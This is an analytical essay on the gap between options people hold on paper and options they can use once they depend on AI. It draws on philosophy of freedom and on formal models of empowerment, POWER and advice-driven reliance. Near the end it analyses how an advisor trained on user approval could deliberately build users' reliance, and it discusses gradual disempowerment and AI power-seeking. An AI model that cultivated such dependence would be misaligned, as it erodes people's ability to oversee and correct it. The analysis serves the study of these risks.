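# Options on paper and options people can use when they depend on AI

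## What it means to have an option and to be able to use it

Political philosophers have long distinguished between what the rules allow a person to do and what that person can actually do. Most of them had poverty and exclusion in mind. For example, the law lets everyone buy a house, but many people could never afford one. The distinction also applies to people and organisations that depend on artificial intelligence (AI). An office can keep full legal authority over an AI system, including the authority to switch it off, but over the years lose the means to use that authority.

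Suppose a public office that decides benefit claims buys an AI system that reads each claim and recommends that an officer grant or refuse it. The rules leave people in charge at three points: an officer may override any recommendation, a claimant who loses may appeal, and the office may cancel the contract and go back to deciding claims by hand.

Five years later those rules haven't changed, but hardly anyone can use them. Officers confirm what the system recommends, and those who joined after the purchase have never decided a claim without it. Claimants don't know how the system arrived at a refusal, so few can say what is wrong with the decision. The manager who asks what cancelling would involve learns that the old procedure is out of date and most of the people who ran it have left.

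A *formal option* is an action that the rules permit and that no one blocks. An *exercisable option* is a formal option that the person or group could carry out with the knowledge, skill, time, money and cooperation they have. The office has three formal options but effectively no exercisable ones.

To "carry out" an option here means to do it acceptably well. Any officer can click the override button, but the rule exists so that officers can override recommendations that are wrong, and an officer who overrode at random wouldn't be doing that. Exercisability therefore comes in degrees. So does *dependency*, a state in which doing a task acceptably requires an AI system's help.

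### Four obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is *deskilling*, which means that a person loses a skill, or never acquires it, because a machine does the task. The loss can be narrow. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the worry that one type of task always goes to the machine first. In the benefits office, that might be working out a household's income from irregular payslips. The officers stay competent at everything else but can't check the figure that decides the claim. The paper offers no sure remedy, because it is usually sensible to hand over the task that frees the most attention. The loss is easier to detect. The office can take the AI away for a while, give officers ordinary claims, and measure their *unassisted performance*, which is how well they do without the AI. Where it has dropped, they need practice.

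An officer could do well on that test and still never use her right to override. *Over-reliance* means following wrong AI advice despite having the means to notice the error. She would have spotted the error on a blank form, but she doesn't look for it when she has a confidently worded recommendation and a long queue. More training won't help much, since she already has the skill. A manager can detect the problem with a *seeded-error test*, mixing known errors in with the real cases and counting how many she catches. The remedies change how the advice reaches her. She might record her own view before the recommendation appears, or get enough time per claim to disagree with it.

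Suppose the system marks a claim as probably fraudulent because of a pattern across a huge number of past files. The officer is skilled and attentive, but she has nothing to check the claim against. This is the *competence gap*, the distance between what the AI does and what the people responsible for it can check. She would miss seeded errors here too, and a manager might well blame carelessness. One way to test whether carelessness is the cause is to give her the complete file and all the time she wants, then see whether she can tell sound recommendations from faulty ones. If she still can't, urging her to be vigilant won't help. The office needs an independent way to check the system, or it has to keep it away from decisions that nobody there can check.

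*Coordination cost* is the difficulty of getting enough people to act together for an option to work. An officer who investigates doubtful recommendations falls behind colleagues who accept them unchecked, so she looks slow in the monthly figures. A claimant who wins an appeal corrects one file but doesn't change the system. Cancelling the contract requires the manager, the finance department, the ministry that now expects data in the new format, and a number of former officers willing to come back. They might all prefer manual work while each waits for the others to act. Testing people one at a time would miss this problem, because everyone involved might pass. An assessment also needs to establish how many people have to act together and whether any procedure lets them do it, such as a group appeal or an agreed date for switching over.

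A manager who mistakes one obstacle for another will spend money on the wrong remedy. A refresher course restores lost skill, but it does little for an officer who has stopped looking and nothing for one who can't check the fraud pattern or can't get the ministry to cooperate. The obstacles also make each other worse. Officers who stop looking get less practice, and as their skill fades, they can check less of the system's work.

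Other obstacles to using an option existed before AI. A claimant who can't afford an unpaid day off for a hearing faces a real barrier to appealing, but would have faced the same barrier when people decided every claim.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between formal rights, which the law states, and effective rights, which people can use in practice, is much older than computing. Louis Blanc, a French revolutionary, complained in 1845 that people had defined freedom by the word "right" and so called the hungry and the ignorant free. He wanted freedom to include the power to exercise one's faculties. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs discussed the passage in *Yes, freedom! But true freedom, freedom for all* in The Brussels Times, describing formal freedom as "the sheer right to do things" and real freedom as the power to do them, which takes resources. For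 example, someone who can't swim well enough to cross the English Channel is formally free to swim it if nobody prevents her, but she isn't really free to.

*Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a discussion of Van Parijs's theory, lists his three conditions for a free society: a well-enforced structure of rights, ownership of oneself, and the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever one might want to do. Only the third condition separates real freedom from formal freedom. The benefits office could enforce all its rules and still not give people that opportunity.

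The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen explained how two people with the same resource can differ in what they are able to do. He used the term *conversion factor* for what turns a resource or right into something a person can do. A bicycle, for example, gives a lot of mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child, but very little to someone who never learned, lives where custom forbids women to cycle, or has no decent road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) applies the same idea to voting: a woman has the right to vote and no one will stop her, but the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

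Some people have a right of appeal but can't use it. A claimant who is used to official letters can write an appeal, but one who reads poorly and has nobody to ask can't. AI can make the right easier or harder to use. If the second claimant gives her refusal letter to a chatbot and receives a competent draft, the right becomes an option she can use, even though she depends on the chatbot for it.

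The definition leaves open whether the AI counts among the means that people "actually have". It does for the claimant, as long as the chatbot remains available to her. The manager thinking about cancelling the contract can't count it, because her staff rely on the system she would be cancelling. The answer depends on whether the means would still be available in the situation where somebody needs the option.

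The philosopher Ian Carter questioned the distinction between formal and substantive freedom, arguing that each way of defining "formal freedom" goes wrong. If it means legal permission together with a legal ban on interference, then a person counts as formally free even while others illegally hold her back, which nobody wants to say. If it means that the law respects every morally just freedom, then people who think justice requires the means to act can no longer distinguish formal from substantive freedom. Sweet (2022) defends the distinction in *An Explanation of the Formal-Substantive Freedom Distinction (and Why it Matters)*, replying that "formal freedom" has more than one meaning and that context settles which one applies. He separates *nominal* permission, which others flout or the state fails to protect, from *actual* permission, which the state upholds while people still lack the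 means to act.

The phrase "that no one blocks" excludes Carter's first case from the definition of a formal option. His other case doesn't arise, because the definition concerns permission, not justice. A supervisor who tears up the override forms is blocking the officers, which is an ordinary abuse. The case is less clear if the supervisor instead sets a quota that leaves no time to disagree with the system. Sweet borrows a somewhat helpful example from the political theorist Dowding, in which an expert darts player stranded on an island without darts has the ability to hit the bull's-eye but lacks the opportunity. An officer under the quota is in much the same position. It seems best to treat her override as a formal option that she can't exercise, and to add that her supervisor caused this.

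### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar to the benefits office case could happen to whole societies. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any takeover. The paper starts from two ways people keep institutions roughly in line with what they want. They do it deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because institutions need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly complies without force. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages as customers. The paper suggests that this need may do more than elections to keep institutions in line, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.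 Its closest real case is a state that lives on oil revenue, which depends less on taxing its citizens and can act more independently of them.

If AI does most of the work, the need for human workers shrinks, and people's deliberate controls weaken too. Workers can still strike, but their employer can use AI instead. Consumers can still choose what to buy, but they have a smaller share of the money. Elections still take place, but the winners ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is. The people who review those systems may also rely on AI. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms and states that insist on slower human oversight lose ground to those that don't, and people stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

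This argument is about the future, and much of it depends on how much human participation AI really replaces. The oil-state comparison supports the idea that governments answer less to people they don't need, but it can't show how far the effect would go, since oil states still rely on human police and clerks. The paper's conclusion, a permanent loss of human influence amounting to an existential catastrophe, would require far more than anything in the benefits office example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) usefully adds that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may retain effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. That seems right, though much depends on whether people can actually use those rights.

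Even readers who doubt the rest of the argument can accept that a government would miss a loss of human control if it only counted the rights people hold over AI systems. In the benefits office, the count is three in both the first year and the fifth, although people have lost the skills, time and cooperation they need to use those rights. Sweet recalls that Black citizens in parts of the American South were formally free to vote while the Democratic Party shut them out of its primaries, which more or less settled elections in a one-party region. Counting the people entitled to vote in November would have missed this exclusion. Party leaders were responsible for it, whereas in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there might be no identifiable person or group responsible.

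The count might eventually fall, but too late to be of much use as a warning. According to the paper, a state that depends less on its citizens also loses less by rolling back their liberties, so rights would disappear after people had lost the leverage to defend them. The paper therefore calls for direct measures of human influence.

### Not wanting to, and not being allowed to

It's easy to confuse an option people can't use with one they choose not to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who could vote but chooses to stay home still has the real freedom to vote. If the benefits office goes a month without an override, we can't tell from the log whether the officers examined every recommendation and agreed with it, or couldn't have found an error if there had been one.

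Losing an ability is not always a problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that delegation is harmless when the delegate is reliable and the displaced skill matters in few important situations. For example, an office might reasonably let its officers forget how to add up columns by hand. Whether they can still do it is a factual question, and people who agree on the answer can still disagree about whether anyone should mind.

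It is much easier to see when an option is removed by law than when people lose the ability to use it. If the ministry abolished the override, there would be a text, a date and a minister to complain to. There is nothing comparable when the last officer who can decide a claim unaided retires.

What people can do can affect what they want. Sen found that people living in deprivation sometimes lower their expectations to cope. Something similar could happen to an officer who has gone years without successfully challenging the system and now says she sees no reason to. She may have carefully judged that the system is good, or she may have stopped wanting to challenge it because she couldn't. Asking her again won't settle which, but giving her some claims to decide without the system would at least show whether she still can.

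## Why counting options does not measure freedom

Measuring freedom in the benefits office by counting rights would show no change over the five years. Counting has some appeal because it doesn't require judging which options a person ought to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a view on which liberty is simply about how many doors are open to a person. Economists have worked out what assumptions are needed to measure freedom this way.

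### Three assumptions that lead to counting

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank *opportunity sets*. An opportunity set is a list of options from which a person can choose one. They proposed three axioms for deciding which of two sets offers more freedom of choice:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: a person with only one option has the same freedom of choice whatever that option is.
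- *Strict monotonicity*: two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Only one ranking satisfies all these seemingly harmless assumptions. Under that ranking, a set with more options always offers more freedom, and sets of equal size always offer equal freedom.

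To see why, suppose one worker can only walk home and another can only take the train. By indifference, they are equally free. If both can now also take the bus, they remain equally free by independence, so {walk, bus} offers the same freedom as {train, bus}. By indifference, the bus alone also offers the same freedom as a taxi alone, and adding the train to each shows that {train, bus} offers the same freedom as {train, taxi}. By transitivity, {walk, bus} offers the same freedom as {train, taxi}, although the two sets share no options. Similar steps show that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

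Monotonicity then implies that {walk, bus} offers more freedom than {walk}. Adding the train to both sets keeps that order, so {walk, bus, train} offers more than {walk, train}. Since all two-option sets offer equal freedom, every three-option set offers more than every two-option set, and the same argument applies to larger sets.

Pattanaik and Xu called the counting rule "naive" and took their result as a sign that something was wrong with the axioms. They suspected the independence axiom, because it ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one commuter has only a train and another has only a red car, and each also gets a blue car. The counting rule ranks them as equally free, but the first can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the colour of a car.

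Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, replaced independence with a weaker condition and represented options as points in a space, placed according to their characteristics. Under her alternative, a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the range the existing options span. If an AI drafting tool offered an officer fifty wordings of the same refusal letter, counting options would show a large gain in freedom, while a measure based on range might show little or none.

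### What the options are worth

Sen objected to the indifference axiom by imagining two rules for how he could get home from the office. One lets him only hop on one leg, and the other lets him only walk. Each leaves him one option, so the axiom implies that he is equally free under both, a conclusion Sen called "absurd". He would obviously choose to walk, and he argued that we can't separate effective freedom from what people prefer. The example is also a problem for monotonicity, since permission to hop adds little or nothing to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

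Klemisch-Ahlert gave an example in which one option might combine enough food with basic liberties, while another means starvation and severe restrictions. It's hard to believe that a person whose only option is the second life has as much freedom as a person whose only option is the first. She showed that anyone who gives up indifference, the assumption that all people with only one option are equally free, can assign each option its own weight and add up the weights. Counting is the special case in which every option has the same weight.

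Somebody still has to choose the weights. If they come from the person's own desires, measured freedom can rise simply because the person wants less. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin noticed this problem in his own early definition of freedom. In a correction quoted in a Mises Institute article, he pointed out that if freedom depended on satisfying desires, he could make people freer by conditioning them to want less. By that measure, an officer who no longer wants to override anything would count as perfectly free.

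The economists Jones and Sugden tried to avoid this by proposing that adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person in the same position would prefer it to everything else in the set, and otherwise makes no difference. The officer's option to override then adds to her freedom, because a reasonable person in her job might well want to override a bad recommendation. But this approach can't be combined with the indifference axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ranks above {hop}. Adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing, so {walk, hop} ranks equal to {walk}. Therefore {walk} ranks above {hop}, which contradicts the indifference axiom.

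Options can also be valuable when nobody currently wants them. The economist David Kreps modelled people who don't know what they will prefer later and so want to keep their choices open. The benefits office might be happy with its AI system today but have a one in ten chance of wanting to cancel it within five years. If cancelling would then save €1 million, the right to cancel is worth about €100,000 on average. But if there is only a one in five chance that staff could still run the manual procedure by then, and cancelling would save nothing if they couldn't, the right is worth about €20,000, even though the number of options is the same in both cases.

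Refining the weights doesn't solve this problem unless the weights also reflect whether people can use the options. The theorem starts from a list of options that someone has already judged to be available. If that list comes from the rulebook, it counts an appeal as a full option even when no claimant knows how to write one. Such an appeal arguably deserves a weight of zero, but then monotonicity fails, because adding it to the list no longer gives anyone more freedom.

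### Whether inability is a lack of freedom

Some philosophers would reply that this confuses freedom with ability. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that you lack political freedom only if other people prevent you from doing something. He thought it would be eccentric to call a man unfree because he can't jump more than ten feet in the air, can't read because he is blind, or can't understand the darker pages of Hegel. By that standard, an officer who has forgotten how to assess a claim has lost an ability but is still free to override the system.

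In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek similarly contrasted freedom from coercion with "freedom from necessity", or release from the circumstances that limit everyone's choices, some people's much more than others'. He thought advocates of the second idea had gained the prestige of the first by quietly changing what "freedom" meant.

This narrower view can be humane. Berlin kept liberty separate from the conditions for using it, but he accepted that a legal right is "nothing to" a man too poor, ignorant or weak to use it, and he didn't think the distinction made the state's duty to provide education and health any less urgent. Suppose a ministry abolished appeals and gave every claimant an excellent chatbot for dealing with officials. Claimants might be able to do more overall, but the ministry would still have taken away their freedom to appeal. If we used one word for both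 changes, the ministry could describe the package as an increase in freedom. The narrower view also makes it easier to say who is responsible for a loss of freedom, because it counts only interference by other people.

In *Freedom and Money*, G. A. Cohen, a former student of Berlin's, accepted for the sake of argument that only interference by other people reduces freedom, but argued that poverty still reduces it. His opponents hold that a poor person lacks means but doesn't suffer interference. Cohen imagined an able-bodied woman who can't afford to visit her sister in Glasgow. She can walk to the train and get on, but if she tries without a ticket, the staff will stop her or throw her off. A ticket would prevent that interference, but she can't afford one.

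Cohen concluded that money is unlike strength or intelligence, because the purpose of money is to remove interference. A rich person is free to take a sweater from a shop by paying for it, while a poor person isn't free to take it at all. Cohen considered the reply that no one is free to take the sweater without paying, which is true but doesn't remove this difference. A defender of the narrow view could say that the shop is protecting its property, and that this kind of interference doesn't count. But that adds a judgment about which interference is justified to a definition that was supposed to be simple.

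The American political philosopher John Rawls held that poverty lowers the worth of a person's liberty without reducing the liberty itself. According to *Freedom, money and justice as fairness* (2017), Cohen's objection threatens a core feature of Rawls's theory if we restate the objection in terms of citizens' "moral powers" instead of interference.

Cohen's argument covers some of the obstacles in the benefits office. If the supplier charges a fee the office can't afford before releasing the office's own records, the supplier is in the position of the train conductor. The argument doesn't cover the officer who has forgotten how to work out a household's income, because nobody would stop her from trying. Cohen set pure inability aside in this argument, although he believed it could also restrict freedom.

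Berlin's later work may come closer to covering her case. In a passage Cohen quotes, Berlin wrote that doors may be closed as a result, "intended or unintended, of alterable human practices". An office that never lets new staff decide a claim unaided could change that practice, and their inability to decide claims alone is an unintended result of it. This wording is much broader than Berlin's earlier statement that coercion requires deliberate interference, and under it he might have had to count some deskilling as a loss of freedom.

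People can agree on what the officer is able to do and still disagree about whether to call it freedom, and that choice affects how freedom is measured. The political theorist Martin van Hees distinguished all the actions that are feasible for a person from the permitted ones, which no one rules out. He studied three measures of negative freedom, meaning freedom from interference. The first counts the permitted actions, the second counts the feasible actions that other people rule out (fewer means more freedom), and the third takes the permitted share of all feasible actions.

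Suppose an action is feasible if the officer has the skill for it. At first she could do ten things with a claim, of which the rules permit six and forbid four. Five years later she has lost the skill for three of the permitted actions and three of the forbidden ones. The number of feasible actions that the rules forbid has fallen from four to one, and the permitted share has risen from 60% to 75%. By both measures she has become freer. Only the number of feasible, permitted actions, which has fallen from six to three, shows the loss.

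### What "can" requires

A measure of exercisable options needs an account of what it means for a person to be able to do something. Physical ability and permission aren't enough. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* imagines an AI that gives you a remote control for the whole universe but doesn't explain any of the buttons, so you have little real power.

Suppose you want to end a drought and have a remote with eight unlabelled buttons, each of which produces a different outcome. One of them brings rain. Another person has a remote with a single button, labelled "rain". By the counting rule, you have much more freedom than she does, but she can end the drought whenever she likes, while you have a one in eight chance of pressing the right button. Information-theoretic measures of empowerment can have the same flaw, because they depend on how many distinct outcomes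 a person's actions can bring about.

Whether people can use a system they don't understand depends partly on how much harm their mistakes would do while they learn. You can quickly learn what a set of buttons does by pressing them one at a time, but this isn't safe if one of them causes a flood that nobody can reverse. An officer might try overriding a few low-stakes recommendations to see how the claims turn out, but the manager can't cancel the whole contract just to find out what would happen.

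Logicians who study strategy in games have a precise way to describe what you lack. The relevant distinction, which arises in the framework of Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, is between knowing that some strategy will work and knowing of a particular strategy that it will work. If K stands for "she knows that" and s for a strategy, the difference lies in the order of two symbols:

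- K ∃s (s works): she knows that there is a strategy that works.
- ∃s K (s works): there is a strategy that she knows works.

There are 40,320 ways to wire eight buttons to eight outcomes. You know that some button brings rain, because one does under every wiring, but you don't know which, because no button brings rain under all of them. You can't follow the instruction "press whichever button brings rain" without knowing which button that is. The logic excludes such instructions by requiring a strategy to be *uniform*, meaning it must prescribe the same action in situations you can't tell apart.

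*Constructive Knowledge*, a paper on the same family of logics, treats ability as requiring enough knowledge and control to identify a strategy and carry it out. In its example, a banker knows the code to a safe and a robber doesn't. The robber could physically enter any code, including the correct one, but we wouldn't normally say that he can open the safe. The banker also changes the code from time to time, so a robber who learned it once might not be able to open the safe next week.

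The officer in the benefits office is often in the robber's position. She may be sure that a few of today's hundred recommendations are wrong. The perfect strategy would be to override exactly those and confirm the rest, and the software lets her do this, but she doesn't know which ones are wrong. If she learns over time where the system tends to make mistakes, an update from the supplier can make that knowledge out of date, much as a new code does for the robber.

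A person who knows what to do may still be unable to do it. According to a traditional philosophical account of ability, the *conditional analysis*, a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer objected that some people can't bring themselves to try. Suppose Sam has a phobia of red sweets so severe that she can't try to reach for one. The sweets are right in front of her, so she would succeed if she tried. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she can take one, which seems wrong.

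An officer who has deferred to the system for years could conceivably be in a similar state. She sees a mistake and knows how to correct it but can't bring herself to contradict the recommendation. If her manager takes the AI away and tells her to decide some claims alone, she may do very well, because following that instruction doesn't require her to contradict a recommendation. The test shows how well she decides claims when told to do it alone, but not whether she could bring herself to overrule the AI in her everyday work.

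This is different from preferring not to override. Sam may badly want a red sweet and still be unable to take one, whereas someone who dislikes sweets could take one if she had a reason to. The test for the officer is whether she would override a recommendation for a good reason, such as that it would plainly leave a family without money for food. If she would, then she is making a choice when she accepts other recommendations. If she wouldn't, she may have lost the option in much the way Sam has. The two cases will often be hard to tell apart, and it would be a mistake to assume that every compliant officer has something like a phobia.

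People also say "can't" when they mean that doing one thing would rule out another. John has promised to have dinner with Latifa, so when William invites him to a film, he says he can't go. He would succeed if he tried, but he would have to miss dinner. When options compete for the same time, counting them is misleading even if each is exercisable. Suppose a thorough check takes an hour and the officer has a hundred claims to decide in a forty-hour week. She can check any one of the claims, but she can't check more than forty. Cohen argued similarly that each member of a group may be free to leave only as long as most of the others stay.

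### When AI makes more options usable

AI can remove these obstacles as well as create them. A chatbot that drafts a claimant's appeal gives her the knowledge she needs to make one. It might also help her start a letter she had been too anxious to write, or save her an afternoon's work. If freedom requires options that people can use, this help makes her freer.

Defenders of this view can point to glasses. A short-sighted woman may be unable to read without them, but nobody thinks that depending on them makes her less free. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many people would be pleased that AI was doing so much valuable work. A measure that treated every use of AI as a loss would count some gains as losses.

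A commenter on the post compared useful technology to a musical instrument. A piano lets people compose music they could never compose with their voices alone. A programming language that controls sound waves directly offers far more options than a piano, because it can produce any sound, but it isn't empowering in the same way. Good tools may help by reducing a huge range of possibilities to something a person can handle. Under the counting rule, switching from the programming language to the piano would be a loss.

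The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI for pictures, which it describes as closer to curation. The person prompting may have thousands of attractive images to choose from and still be unable to get the one she had in mind. Better tools could give her that control, but the contrast suggests checking whether people get what they set out to get, as well as how much they produce.

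The comparison with glasses also leaves out who controls the tool. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. He called this condition *domination*. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who may let the slave do almost anything. The slave still acts only by the master's permission and has good reason to keep him happy. Pettit therefore asked not only how many doors are open, as Berlin did, but also whether a doorkeeper could close them.

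A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers may be able to raise the price, change how the chatbot answers, stop it from drafting complaints against public bodies, or withdraw it altogether. An optician has no such control over glasses a customer already owns. The claimant can appeal now, but she could lose that option through a decision she has no part in. The benefits office has the same problem on a larger scale. If it can't operate without its supplier, its manager may hesitate to complain about the supplier's mistakes, even if the supplier has never threatened anyone.

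Pettit's argument shows that such an option is insecure, but not that it is worthless. Before the claimant had a chatbot, she might have depended on a nephew who wrote letters for her when he had time and they were on good terms. In that case, she now depends on the chatbot instead, which may well be more reliable. Someone who had nobody to ask has gained an option she didn't have before.

In some cases the objection fails completely. If several companies offer chatbots that can write a decent appeal, none of them has much power over the claimant. As Hayek said of markets in general, we can turn to another seller if one refuses us, whereas a monopolist has us at his mercy. The claimant can probably switch chatbots in minutes, but the office may have a dozen possible suppliers and still be unable to switch, because five years of its records are in a format that only its current supplier can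 read. Competition also offers less protection if the rival products all run on the same model, since one company could then withdraw or change all of them.

The objection is also weak where the user controls the tool. If the claimant runs a suitable program on her own computer, and no outside company can switch it off or change it, the program is much more like a pair of glasses. The law can also offer some protection, for example by requiring a supplier to give notice and hand over records in a usable form before it ends a service. These arrangements protect her access to the tool, but they don't ensure that its advice is good. The program may still draft a hopeless appeal, and she may be unable to tell.

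Losing the tool would also affect people differently. If both lost their tools, a claimant who could never write an appeal without a chatbot would be back where she started, but an officer who has forgotten how to decide claims by hand would be worse off than before the office bought its system. Both may be equally dependent today, so an assessment of how AI has changed their options has to include what each could do before they had it.

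## Mathematical models of power lost through advice and delegation

Researchers have proposed several ways to quantify how much power a person or group has. The benefits office is a simple test for each one. A measure that has the same value in the first year and the fifth can't detect what the officers have lost.

### Empowerment and POWER

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of "how much control or influence" an agent has, a phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes from their work. They borrowed the idea of *channel capacity* from communication engineering, where it means the most information a sender can get through a line. In their version, a person "sends" actions into the world and outcomes come out at the other end:

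empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the person's action and S is the outcome. The mutual information I(A; S) measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It depends on how often the person takes each action, so the formula uses the frequencies p(a) that make it largest. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines the outcome as what the agent's own sensors later detect.

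If someone presses each of the universal remote's eight unlabelled buttons equally often, an observer who has the wiring diagram but can't see the buttons faces eight equally likely outcomes. Identifying the outcome would take three yes-or-no questions, so the observer's uncertainty is 3 bits. Seeing which button the person presses removes all of it. No other set of frequencies would let the observer remove more uncertainty this way, so the remote gives its user log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

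Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the user knows what the buttons do. She has 3 bits with the manual and 3 bits without it. Someone with a single button labelled "rain" has 0 bits, because pressing it can have only one result. (If leaving the remote alone counts as an action with its own outcome, the figures are about 3.2 bits and 1 bit.)

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that when the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events. It then ranks situations in the same order as counting outcomes would. By this measure, an officer who can grant or refuse a claim has 1 bit of empowerment per claim, even after five years of confirming whatever the system recommends.

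Empowerment would fall to about 0.53 bits per claim if the software reversed a random 10% of her decisions. If it reversed all of them, empowerment would return to 1 bit, because an officer who knew about the fault could enter the opposite of what she wanted, though one who didn't know would get every decision wrong.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that empowerment counts influence over things nobody cares about. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven switches that have no effect on them. Another locks the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she likes. She has 9 bits of empowerment with the first assistant and only about 3.7 with the second, so an AI system built to maximise her empowerment would block her goals.

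In 2021, Turner and colleagues brought goals into the calculation with POWER, a measure that averages how well someone could do at each of many possible goals by acting perfectly. The average requires a *prior*, a set of weights for how likely each goal is. Suppose one remote can produce rain, snow or wind, and another only sunshine. If you are equally likely to want any of the four, the first remote gives you a 75% chance of getting what you want and the second 25%. If there is a 90% chance that you want sunshine, the figures are 10% and 90%, so the ranking reverses although the remotes are the same. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, cites critics who argue that Turner's theorems about why AI systems would seek power depend mostly on the prior. He adds that POWER does not distinguish control from luck, because someone who receives rewards whatever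 she does has high POWER and no influence. POWER would also fail to register the loss in the benefits office, since an officer who has forgotten how to assess a claim could still do well if she acted perfectly.

### Reliance that grows with use

Oberman's own model is about an AI system that can only give advice. Some AI safety researchers have proposed restricting powerful systems to answering questions, arguing that people can always ignore the answers. Oberman accepts that a person may be free to ignore any single answer, but he asks what happens after prolonged use. In his example, a driver starts by checking an assistant's directions. They are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows them turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone.

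Let e be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the advice says with probability e, and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − e. Her reliance then changes:

e′ = (1 − d)e + n(1 − e)

Here e′ is her reliance in the next round, d is the rate at which reliance fades, and n is the rate at which the latest message builds it. A plain answer might have an n of zero, while a flattering message that encourages her to come back has a higher n. Because of the factor (1 − e), each message turns only part of her remaining independence into reliance, so e can never exceed 1.

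Oberman defines the advised person's power as the value she can guarantee whatever the advisor says. To calculate it, we hold e at its current level and find the plan that gives her the best result under the worst possible advice. The plan covers only the rounds in which she acts on her own, and it can't depend on the content of the advice. This measure expresses Pettit's idea of domination numerically, because it depends on what the advisor could do to her, even if the advisor never does it.

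In the paper's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between A, a hard task worth 1 to her, and B, an easy task worth 0. Left alone, she always chooses A. The worst advisor always recommends B, and she follows the advice with probability e, so she can guarantee herself an average of only 1 − e per round.

If n = 0.01, d = 0, e starts at 0, and every message builds reliance, her remaining independence shrinks by 1% per round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so her reliance e is about 0.63. The value she can guarantee per round has fallen from 1 to about 0.37, although nobody has removed A or made it harder and she still values it as much as at the start.

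If reliance fades, it settles where the amount gained in each round equals the amount lost, so n(1 − e) = de, which gives e = n/(n + d). With n = 0.01 and no fading, e approaches 1. It settles at 0.5 if reliance fades at the same rate as it builds, and at 0.2 if it fades four times as fast. So under this model, breaks from the advisor could greatly reduce reliance.

The loss doesn't depend on the details of this example. Oberman proves that raising e can never increase the value a person can guarantee, whatever she values, provided that the advice can recommend anything she might have done anyway. An advisor she follows 60% of the time can do everything that an advisor she follows 40% of the time can do, because it can use the extra influence to recommend what she was going to do. Its worst advice is therefore at least as bad for her.

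An advisor could come to build reliance without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains the advisor to earn the user's approval, and users who already defer to it question its answers less and rate them higher. In the example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now but can raise it by up to 0.01 in every later round. Whether the later gains outweigh the initial loss depends on how much weight the training gives to later rounds. If each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, the advisor's best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until e is about 0.47, and then stop, because too little independence remains for later gains to make up for the lost approval. If each round counts for 99% as much, it continues for 229 rounds, until e is about 0.90. Below roughly 91%, it never starts. The argument for this incentive depends on Oberman's assumption that reliance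 raises approval.

### Whether a lower guarantee is a real loss

The payoff a person can guarantee may fall even when her actual payoff doesn't. Suppose the advisor always recommends A. The person then earns 1 in every round, just as she would alone, but she can guarantee only 1 − e. In Oberman's view, she has still lost control, because she couldn't resist if the advice turned bad.

This matters more when the advice is better than her own judgment. Suppose an officer decides 85% of claims correctly on her own and the system is right about 95% of them. If she follows it 63% of the time, she will get about 91% right, so claimants are better off. But the share she is guaranteed to get right, even if the advice is always wrong, falls from 85% to about 31%. An office that looked only at this guarantee would reject a helpful system, but if it looked only at accuracy, it would miss how exposed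 it was to a bad update.

What an officer can guarantee depends largely on whether she would keep following the advice once it got worse. Oberman deliberately keeps reliance the same whatever the quality of the advice, so that the analysis focuses on the worst case. But a driver who follows directions every day would probably still refuse to drive into a lake. If an officer would notice a mistake that obvious, she can guarantee much more than 1 − e. If the mistakes look like ordinary recommendations, the model may be about right. To apply the formula to a real office, we would want to know how often officers follow wrong advice, which their overall rate of agreement doesn't measure.

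Oberman says the model leaves out loss of skill. In the model, what the person would do alone never changes. If she also got worse at task A and succeeded only 70% of the time, her guarantee after 100 rounds would be about 0.26 instead of 0.37. Taking the advisor away would bring e back to zero but wouldn't restore her skill.

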